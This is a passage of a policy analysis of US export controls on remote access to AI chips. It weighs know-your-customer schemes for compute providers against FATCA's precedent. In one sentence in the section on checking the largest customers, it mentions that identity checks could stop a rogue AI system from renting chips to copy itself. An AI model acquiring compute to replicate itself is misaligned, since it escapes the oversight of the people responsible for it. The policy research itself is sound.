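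The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one, so operators that count the chips at each site separately may break the rule by accident. It is less clear what happens if the Hangzhou company rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. Each operator might remain below the limit, although training one model across three sites is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how chips are counted to be major subjects of public comment.

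"Commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, are exempt. To use this exemption, an operator needs to know what its customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is, and the customer's description of that use may be hard to verify.

Data centers that already supplied such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The main threat to them is losing access to later chips, which matters a great deal to an operator that has to replace its equipment every few years. BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and operators that relied on the 2009 advice are likely to dispute them.

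A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian operator therefore has to wait for a license that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. But the exemption covers only this second requirement, so the American company's data center would still need a license to serve the Hangzhou company on that scale.

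In the rule, Commerce also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It has not offered those governments anything like FATCA's intergovernmental agreements.

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, which the 2018 law allows (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It will accept comments until January 19, 2027. The threshold, the exemptions and the list of countries could still change, and there is no record yet of how BIS decides applications or how thoroughly operators investigate their customers.

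### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap in the 2018 law by letting the government control remote access. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Commerce could then regulate remote access to chips in Virginia as well as Malaysia, and would no longer have to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of the chips. The act would not directly require identity checks, but companies would struggle to obey limits on foreign users without knowing which users are foreign.

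The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a similar bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators. The Senate had taken no further action by June, and the bill does not appear to have become law by December.

The Chip Security Act has better prospects this year. It would require Commerce to ensure that exported chips have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress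 nearly always passes, and expected to release the final text in December.

Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits and a location check over the internet. In the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Rehman points out that periodic audits may give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors address this by making some visits at short notice.

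Neither mechanism would identify the person using the chip. The Hangzhou company could rent 2,000 chips in Malaysia, and each would pass a location check because it had never left its licensed address. The act would help BIS catch smugglers but would do little to enforce the November rule against an operator that lied about its customers.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act might help more with such operators because it would reward whistleblowers who report export violations. An employee who sets up accounts at a data center may know who the real customer is even when the paperwork names someone else, as Bradley Birkenfeld did at UBS. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), but the House had not yet acted.

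## Three views on making foreign data centers identify their customers

The November 2026 rule makes data centers abroad check whether their large customers come from a short list of countries. In 2023, two researchers proposed checking customers of every nationality, including Americans, if they rented enough computing power to train one of the world's most advanced AI models. Some critics say such checks would drive customers to other suppliers. Others fear the checks would work and give one government too much power over who uses AI.

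### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023) made the original proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting because they thought it would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips or find other suppliers. They argued that rentals are easier to control than sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't take a chip back.

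The checks would apply once a customer's total use of computing power passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the number of calculations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much computing power. Because cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, a provider could work out the total from its bills without looking at the customer's data or code. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would have to cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

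To pass the check, a company would supply proof of incorporation, a list of its directors and a general description of how it planned to use the chips. The provider would also identify the company's owners and key staff and record details including their home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers. The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the US Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile.

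The profile might include unexplained funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. A provider might therefore have to report an honest company for planning an unusually large model. Egan and Heim add that identity checks could help stop a rogue AI system from renting chips to copy itself.

Egan and Heim base their scheme on American rules against money laundering, and also treat those rules as a warning. The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators barely enforced it from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began splitting their cash into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme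 to cost far less because it would affect so few companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave cloud companies a larger role. A provider would also protect its customers' AI models from theft, check that customers had told regulators the truth about their work, and cut off those who broke the rules. The paper used the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, enough to keep tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips busy for about three months.

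The November 2026 rule applies to much smaller customers. A customer at the rule's limit would need roughly ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at the efficiency Heim and colleagues assume.

An AI company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its training among several providers, much as bank customers split their cash. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult because each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a company would have to split the next one among around ten large providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the risk more seriously, noting that a customer refused by one provider could spread its work over several providers or countries.

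Some AI companies, including Google, run their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and a whistleblower program for such cases.

### Making access to chips depend on a country's rules

Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy to reach foreign companies that own their chips, and keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve. Heim and colleagues describe that threat in more detail, suggesting that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their data centers properly. They compare this with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering that countries must meet to have full access to the US banking system. They cite Farrell and Newman for this comparison, whose work on financial chokepoints describes the same kind of power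 as coercion.

Heim and colleagues also expect conflicts with European privacy law. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and this government could share some information with Washington. The plan closely resembles a Model 1 agreement, though they don't mention FATCA. The main difference is that a provider would report to its customer's government instead of its own.

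*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country might have to license every data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed operator would have to account for its chips, refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies, and report customers who trained advanced models or used them for high-risk purposes. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

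Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues base these restrictions partly on the FATF and partly on aviation. An international agency audits each country's supervision of air safety, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that supervision falls short. An airline that wants to fly to New York therefore has a reason to press its own government to meet the standard.

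Countries often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers, because they lose trade when they do it themselves. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A country would then have to change its law to avoid enforcing them. Congress tried something similar with FATCA's tax on passthru payments, which would have made banks inside the system penalize those outside it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left their system, others might follow.

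Heim is an author of all three papers and Trager of two, so the papers are better read as one group's developing ideas than as independent support for each other. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls bank customer checks a "strong precedent" and proposes that large cloud companies everywhere refuse unverified users computing power above a set threshold.

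### The objection that customers would go elsewhere

Most industry objections date from April 2024, when companies and campaign groups commented on the Commerce Department's plan to identify foreign customers of US cloud companies. CCIA, a trade association whose members include major US cloud providers, argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that hackers would easily pass the checks with stolen identities. It also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that worked through other people's hijacked routers, which no identity check at a cloud company would have stopped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the plan relied on hackers to tell the truth about who they were.

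Honest customers would bear much of the burden. CCIA said that a provider would have to check every customer, including Americans, to find out which ones were foreign. Foreign banks had much the same problem under FATCA. Some cloud companies also give small businesses and charities free protection against cyberattacks, and CCIA warned that the cost of the checks could end many of these services. It wanted the government to encourage programs for detecting abuse rather than require these checks. The plan offered an exemption to companies with such programs, but CCIA complained that Commerce could withdraw it at any time.

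These criticisms apply less to Egan and Heim's scheme. Someone with a stolen credit card can rent a small server in minutes, but a company that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff. It could still hide its owners behind a shell company, as some UBS clients did, and Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk.

Both plans could drive customers away. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, warned that foreign users might "look elsewhere" for cloud services, including to less secure providers. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other industry groups asked Commerce to consider limiting reports on AI training to customers from "countries of concern". They feared that reporting on other customers would damage relations with allies that rely on American cloud companies.

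Cloud companies have a commercial interest in this argument, since they would pay for the checks and lose any customers who left. But the scheme's supporters share this worry. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who especially value privacy may move to countries with lighter rules. Heim and colleagues add that the most dangerous projects would also have a strong reason to move, which would leave the United States knowing less about them than before.

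The industry is also divided. Microsoft proposed customer checks for advanced AI in 2023, and two of its employees helped write the certification proposal, though not on the company's behalf. Large companies can afford such checks more easily than smaller competitors, and Heim and colleagues worry that new rules could strengthen the biggest providers. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized companies.

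The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued that some loss of business shouldn't rule out effective identity checks. It said cloud companies may have too little reason to stop anonymous customers from harming other people, because the companies don't bear all of that harm themselves.

In 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which favored close allies, raised the related question of whether whole countries would turn to other suppliers. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expected the less favored countries to seek better treatment first, and thought they might then move closer to China or, more disruptively, form their own bloc. The administration abandoned the rule before these predictions could be tested.

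Nobody has a good estimate of how many customers would leave. CCIA and the Center for Democracy & Technology gave none, and Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily AI companies would move to avoid supervision.

Customer checks could also miss dangerous uses of AI even if nobody left. Egan and Heim's threshold counts the computing power used to develop a model, but companies can also improve results by using more each time they run the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could watch for suspiciously heavy use of this kind. It suggests that such use probably won't stay unusual enough to stand out, and cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

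### The objection that the checks would give one government too much power

A cloud company that checks its customers would combine the two kinds of network power that Farrell and Newman describe, surveillance and exclusion. It would have records of who uses its chips and could cut off any customer. A government that controlled the company could use both powers.

Suppose a startup in Paris asks an American cloud company for enough chips to train a model much larger than any that exists. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the request alone could lead the provider to report the startup to the Commerce Department. American officials might then learn about its plans before the French government did. The Americans might use the report only to assess safety, but the Commerce Department also promotes American business. Heim and colleagues think it would help for one department to manage both AI's risks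 and its opportunities for industry, though a French competitor of an American AI company might reasonably disagree.

Civil-liberties groups raised more specific objections to the 2024 plan. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the plan's reports on AI training, which would have included customers' names and payment details, would violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under that act, the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get such records. The Center also thought the plan defined a reportable model so loosely that it would include almost any large model.

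The plan would have made providers keep foreign customers' details for two years after the customers closed their accounts, even if no one suspected them of anything. The Center for Democracy & Technology called this disproportionate. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), such records would attract hackers and government demands for data. The Brussels court has similar doubts about FATCA.

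CCIA also warned that other governments might copy the checks and use them to find dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. Resellers of American cloud services would hold customer records abroad, where local authorities could demand them. If a group documenting police abuses rented storage from a local reseller, for example, the police could get its members' names. These risks are real even though CCIA has a commercial interest in the issue.

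*Long arm US AI regulation reaches through cloud*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, calls the 2024 plan's powers to ban foreign customers "extraordinary". If Commerce banned a whole country, a hospital there could lose its cloud service because of someone else's actions.

The United States has since attached customer checks to particular chip deals, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. Negotiating each deal separately gives officials more freedom to favor or punish a country than a published rule would.

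Egan and Heim call their scheme a "flexible foundation" because the government could later add other conditions, such as the use of safe methods to develop AI. A later government could use the same flexibility to pursue trade or political aims.

Heim and colleagues recognize that foreign customers have reasons for distrust. They note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Chinese law requires companies to help China's intelligence services when told to. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

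The researchers reply that their scheme would mainly affect a few large companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals. But Egan and Heim's checks would still collect the home addresses of the people who own and run those companies. Heim and colleagues also hope that special hardware will let customers prove they are following the rules without revealing their code or data, though the technology was not ready for this use in 2024. Even if it works, it would limit only what a provider can see, and a government could still order the provider to cut a customer off.

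An international organization like the one Trager and colleagues propose could make it harder for one government to decide alone. But they suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI industries more influence over it, because those countries might otherwise refuse to join. They also warn that governments could use its inspections to steal AI secrets from rivals, as some are believed to have done through the international agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

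## Where the comparison between dollars and chips holds and where it fails

Supporters of customer checks think foreign data centers need American chips badly enough to accept conditions to get them. Critics who fear giving one government too much power mostly agree, but those who expect customers to leave doubt it. FATCA worked on most banks because they couldn't easily give up American income. Chips may be even harder to give up, but a data center can keep using a chip for years after buying it, while a bank receives income all year.

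### Whether data centers could do without American chips

A bank that wanted to avoid FATCA could sell its American bonds and buy European ones. A data center in Malaysia has fewer alternatives to Nvidia. AMD and Google, which also design AI chips, are American too, and the foreign direct product rule covers most advanced chips from Taiwan and South Korea. Buying a foreign-made server with American chips doesn't avoid the controls either. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but the November rule does not, as Morrison Foerster points out.

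Huawei is the main alternative to US chip suppliers. In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a license. FATCA never penalized banks for buying alternatives to US assets, such as European bonds.

American chips have lost the most market share in China itself. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in an interview for the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC estimated Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier,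 according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary of the same estimates by the investment firm AdValorem.

The US controls explain only part of Nvidia's decline. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips in China, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese companies need their government's approval to import Nvidia's. The figures fit Egan and Heim's warning that cutting off Chinese companies would speed up the development of Chinese chips, although China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls.

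IDC counts chips, but a Chinese chip usually does less work. By Huawei's own figures, the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has a processing performance (TPP) of about 12,800, compared with 15,800 for Nvidia's H200 and roughly 36,000 for the B200 that Nvidia was selling outside China that year. Huawei can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, but this uses more electricity. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese designers together had more than half of their home market by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

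The IDC figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), some Malaysian data center projects depend on AI demand from Chinese companies. That demand suggests Chinese companies still can't get all the computing power they want at home.

China's supply of chips also depends on imported machines. Its advanced factories print circuits with deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which come mainly from the Dutch company ASML. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bring these machines under US export rules unless allied governments restricted their sale and servicing. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the investment consultancy Capstone, concludes that a ban would "effectively cripple" China's ability to make leading-edge chips at scale if governments enforced it worldwide.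 The United States would need the Dutch government's help or would have to coerce a Dutch company, whereas it needed no foreign help to tax dividends leaving New York.

American companies also dominate cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly 60% of the world market in 2025, by industry estimates, while Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had about 4%. But a customer who dislikes American rules can switch to a provider in Jakarta or Paris much more easily than that provider can replace its chips. The worry that customers would leave is therefore a strong objection to rules that bind only American cloud companies, such as the 2024 proposal. Except for customers inside China, it is a weaker objection to conditions on chips, because those conditions apply to any provider that uses the chips.

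### What a refusal would cost a data center

In this example, which uses invented figures, a data center has 10,000 chips. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cables, costs $40,000 and lasts five years, or $8,000 a year. Customers pay $16,000 a year to rent it, and electricity, staff and the building cost $4,000 a year. The operator's annual profit is $4,000 per chip, or $40 million in total. Its chips are of mixed ages, so it replaces 2,000 at the start of each year.

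Suppose the United States stops the data center from buying more chips just before a replacement is due. Its number of working chips then falls by 2,000 a year. The table compares its losses with those of the bank in the earlier FATCA example. That bank normally made $2 million a year from American bonds and would lose $3 million a year to the 30% tax if it refused to cooperate.

| Year | Working chips | Data center's lost profit | Share of its normal profit | Bank's loss as a share of its normal profit |
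|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | $8 million | 20% | 150% |
| 2 | 6,000 | $16 million | 40% | 150% |
| 3 | 4,000 | $24 million | 60% | 150% |
| 4 | 2,000 | $32 million | 80% | 150% |
| 5 | 0 | $40 million | 100% | 150% |

The bank loses more than its whole profit in the first year. The data center stays profitable for four years, and at first it has more cash than usual, because it saves $80 million on new chips and gives up only $24 million in rent, net of running costs. But the bank can end its losses at any time by selling the bonds, while the data center has to find another supplier.

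The age of the chips makes a large difference. If the operator had bought all 10,000 the month before, it would lose almost nothing for five years. If it had planned to double in size, it would lose another $40 million a year in expected profit as soon as the new building was ready. The threat is therefore strongest during a boom like Malaysia's, which brought in RM123.5 billion of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. Mustaffa also reports that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks. A bank that doubts an operator's future supply of chips may refuse it a loan well before its existing chips wear out.

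An operator with no long-term plans has less to lose from a refusal. Suppose a Chinese company offers 25% above the usual rent for 2,000 chips. The operator gains $8 million a year, the same amount it loses in the first year of a refusal. Over five years it would gain at most $32 million, since it has no chips left in the fifth, and lose $120 million. A company that intends to stay in business would turn the offer down, but one set up to run for a year might accept.

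### Pressure after the sale

The United States has several ways to keep pressure on an operator that already has its chips. The November rule covers software and technology associated with the chips, so Nvidia could need a license to supply some updates or technical help to a data center that rents to Chinese companies on a large scale. But the operator could keep running the software it already has, and export rules generally don't restrict software that anyone can download freely. The chips would still work without Nvidia's support, though losing it would be a growing nuisance, especially when customers wanted to run new kinds of models.

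A stronger penalty is placement on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign companies and people who need a license to receive American products. BIS says it will consider adding people and companies that help others evade the November rule, or temporarily banning exports to them. A listed operator could lose network equipment, spare parts and other controlled goods as well as chips. BIS can also list the people behind a short-lived company, who might otherwise start again under a new name.

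Income from cloud contracts comes closest to the steady income that FATCA taxed. American cloud companies often rent space or computing power from foreign data centers. If one rented half the chips in the example, it would pay the operator $80 million a year, and the operator would lose that income from the end of the contract until it found another customer. An American company worried about export rules might end such a contract without an order from Washington, much as a cautious New York bank might close the account of a foreign bank with no FATCA number.

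Operators with such contracts, or with plans to expand, are therefore under pressure much like that which FATCA puts on banks, but an operator with new chips, local customers and no wish to grow could ignore the United States for years. BIS will get its first evidence on this after the February 2027 license deadline for data centers that already serve large Chinese customers.

### What a data center can find out about its customers

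A data center operator usually knows its large customers better than a bank knows its depositors, because even a big operator may have only a few dozen such customers, while a large bank has millions of accounts.

Chips are easier to hide than bank deposits. A bank has to keep a record of every deposit or the depositor couldn't claim the money, but a stolen or smuggled chip works without a record of who owns it. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The top of that range would be a substantial fraction of Nvidia's legal sales there, and the bottom would be trivial. Customer checks are no use against smuggled chips once they reach a data center in China whose operator does not intend to report.

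Even a prominent suspect can be hard to investigate. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A photograph in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) shows a large data center that Megaspeed was still building in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, in October 2026.

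Remote rental was easier to observe while it was mostly legal, because nobody had much reason to hide it. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the new rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese companies used. Now that large rentals need a license, some customers will probably try to hide their ties to China, as some of UBS's clients tried to hide their ties to the United States.

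Shell companies could make this fairly easy. The license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a company that Chinese investors own but run from Singapore might fall outside it, although the operator must still look into the investors. In September 2025, BIS issued a broader ownership rule that would extend restrictions on companies on the Entity List and similar lists to their affiliates. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027.

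Tax authorities have had the same trouble identifying who owns the companies that banks report under the CRS. Data centers have far fewer large customers to investigate than banks do, so they could identify owners more reliably, but like banks they have a reason not to try very hard when a customer is profitable.

### What a customer's name reveals

A tax inspector needs little more than a name and a balance. If a bank reports that an American has $1 million and earned $40,000 in interest, the inspector can compare the $40,000 with her tax return. An official who learns from a data center that a company rented 2,000 chips for three months knows roughly how much computing the company could do, but not whether it designed drugs, ranked videos or trained a model that can break into computers.

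A company's name is usually enough to apply a rule about countries, such as the November rule, as long as the company is honest about its owners. The name is less useful to officials worried about dangerous AI from any country. Egan and Heim argue that knowing who is using unusual amounts of computing power would warn officials of major advances earlier and let them ask more specific questions. They don't claim that identity checks would reveal what a model can do.

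A model's developer can also change how it uses the chips at any time. A customer that passes a check in January as a maker of translation software can start training a hacking model in February on the same chips, under the same contract, and its bill would look the same. Banks don't have this problem, because $40,000 of interest is taxable whatever the customer does with it.

The United States already collects the names of some remote users. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), anyone who applies to sell chips at about the H200's level to China must name the remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer must also check its own customers and limit what they do with the chips. This list of remote users is the closest thing in US chip rules to a FATCA report, although the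 seller files it once with the application instead of every year.

BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year from the change, whereas the IRS handles millions of FATCA reports. With so few applications, officials could read each one and telephone the applicant, which may be a bigger advantage for compute rules than the design of the forms. That advantage would shrink if the United States required reports on every customer above a low threshold. The November threshold allows about 760 H200s but about 330 B200s, so a rule that now covers large customers will cover smaller ones as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

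### Whether governments would sign agreements

The US Treasury needed foreign governments' cooperation on FATCA because their privacy and secrecy laws stopped banks from reporting. No comparable law seems to stop a Malaysian data center from asking where a customer's parent company is and refusing service based on the answer. The United States can therefore get much of what it wants directly from operators, and it has less reason to offer governments a deal like the Model 1 agreements, under which banks report to their own tax authority.

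Governments in Southeast Asia have so far been cooperative in public. On November 18, two days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore said it was discussing the details with US authorities and didn't condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). In 2012, by contrast, several European governments objected to FATCA before they negotiated. Malaysia had less time to object, and the nearly $100 billion of data center investment it has attracted since 2021 depends on American chips.

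These governments cooperate publicly, but they may not want to monitor their data centers for Washington. In one possible bargain, Malaysia would inspect its operators and report violations, and the United States would drop the license requirement for ordinary shipments to Malaysia. Malaysia took a step in this direction in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Many US allies have no legal equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but most could control advanced chips to some extent under existing laws.

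Under FATCA, the United States asked governments for information about Americans, and few voters in Spain or Thailand minded if Americans paid more tax. Under compute rules, it asks them to turn away Chinese companies, and China is a major trading partner of all five countries on the list. A Malaysian minister who signed a formal agreement would have to defend it in Beijing as well as at home. The minister can more easily explain telling operators to obey foreign law than writing that law into Malaysian law.

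A worldwide agreement also seems less necessary than it was for bank accounts. Money can move to almost any country in a day, so the CRS needed more than a hundred members. A large data center needs land, a power supply and years of construction, and few countries have many such centers. US agreements with ten or fifteen governments could cover most large data centers outside China.

### European data rules and blocking laws

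European privacy law would be a smaller obstacle for compute rules than it has been for FATCA, because it protects people and most large compute customers are companies. But the names and addresses of a customer's owners and directors are personal data, so a European data center would still need a legal basis for sending them abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign authority generally needs support from an international agreement or some other ground in the regulation.

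The Brussels court in JC's case has doubts about FATCA partly because it doesn't select risky accounts in advance. A compute rule with a high threshold is more selective, since it ignores everyone who rents fewer than several hundred chips, so it might survive a ruling that ended FATCA transfers from Belgium. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers information about companies too. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would break EU or national law. A European operator could cite this as a reason not to give a customer's business records to the Commerce Department.

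Lawfare warned in April 2024 that the American plan to identify cloud customers could worry both allies and adversaries about privacy, dependence on large American companies and the reach of US law. Those worries could persuade European governments to demand the right to receive any reports themselves, but are less likely to make Europe forbid compliance. The EU's 1996 blocking statute bars European companies from obeying a list of foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the list, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them.

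### China's response

China has a stronger reason to resist. The November rule is aimed at Chinese companies, most of which broke no law by renting chips in Malaysia. Unlike American tax evaders, they have a powerful government to defend them. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it contradicted understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified a measure in its statement.

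Among China's options is its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A data center operator in Johor that also does business in Shanghai could face a Chinese lawsuit for refusing a customer and an American penalty for accepting one, much as UBS faced conflicting orders from Florida and Bern. An operator with no business in China has much less to fear from a Chinese court.

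China also controls goods that the rest of the world needs. Under Chinese pressure, the United States suspended its broader ownership rule on exports to Chinese-owned companies in November 2025, after about six weeks. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. No government ever got the United States to suspend FATCA, although European governments did persuade it to change how banks reported.

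Beijing criticizes US restrictions on American chips, but it has also made its companies less dependent on those chips by encouraging them to buy Chinese ones. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that analysts expect the two Chinese designers to take a larger share of the market. If these companies have chips to spare, they could sell them to the foreign data centers that the United States cuts off. For now, China's own demand probably absorbs most of what they can make, and BIS's warning about Ascend chips would deter a foreign operator that still hoped to buy from Nvidia.

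### Other uses of the data

FATCA data is subject to fairly strict limits. The agreements generally allow each government to use it only for tax purposes, and US law makes it a crime for an official to disclose tax records without permission. But these protections have exceptions, and in April 2025 the US Treasury relied on one when it agreed to give immigration officials taxpayers' addresses. That agreement soon faced a challenge in court.

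Compute data has weaker limits because the government's stated purpose is broad. BIS says the November rule protects "national security or foreign policy interests", with examples that range from weapons design to disinformation. A list of who rents chips in Singapore could also help officials enforce sanctions, prepare for trade talks or learn which foreign companies compete with American ones, all of which could count as foreign policy.

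US law protects such records from the public. The Export Control Reform Act keeps information from license applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, and another law punishes officials who reveal companies' trade secrets without authorization. These laws bar an official from giving a startup's plans to its competitor, but they do much less to stop the Commerce Department from sharing the plans with another part of the government.

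An agreement with a foreign government could set tighter limits by restricting the data to named purposes, requiring both sides to delete it after a few years, and letting the foreign government suspend reports if the United States broke the terms. It could also leave most records with the operator, as Egan and Heim suggest. Foreign governments insisted on similar protections for tax data before sending it. They have less chance to do so now because the United States can put conditions on chips without their help.

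### How far compute meets the conditions for FATCA's success

| Condition | FATCA | Compute in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms need something the United States controls | Most international banks wanted American securities for themselves or their clients | Most data centers outside China need American-designed chips; companies inside China need them less each year | Mostly |
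| The United States can act alone | Payments left from American territory | It also depends on factories and machine makers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere | Partly |
| The penalty starts quickly and continues | 30% of each payment | Up to five years' delay for an operator with new chips; faster for one that is growing or rents to American companies | Partly |
| The penalty is routine | Payers look up a number and deduct the tax | Officials decide each license, so politics can affect the result | Mostly not |
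| Firms can identify their customers | Yes, except behind companies and trusts | Yes for large customers, with the same exception; smuggled chips escape the checks | Partly |
| The report answers the government's question | A name, balance and income show most of what a tax inspector needs | A name and a bill show who rented the chips, but not why | For rules about countries, but not for AI safety |
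| Governments put the rules into their own law | 113 jurisdictions have an agreement or the terms of one | Malaysia has told operators to comply, but there are no agreements like FATCA's | Not yet |
| No powerful state defends the targets | Few governments wanted to protect American tax evaders | China objects and can retaliate | No |
| The law limits other uses of the data | Tax secrecy laws and treaties, with exceptions | Confidentiality rules that mainly prevent disclosure outside the government | Partly |
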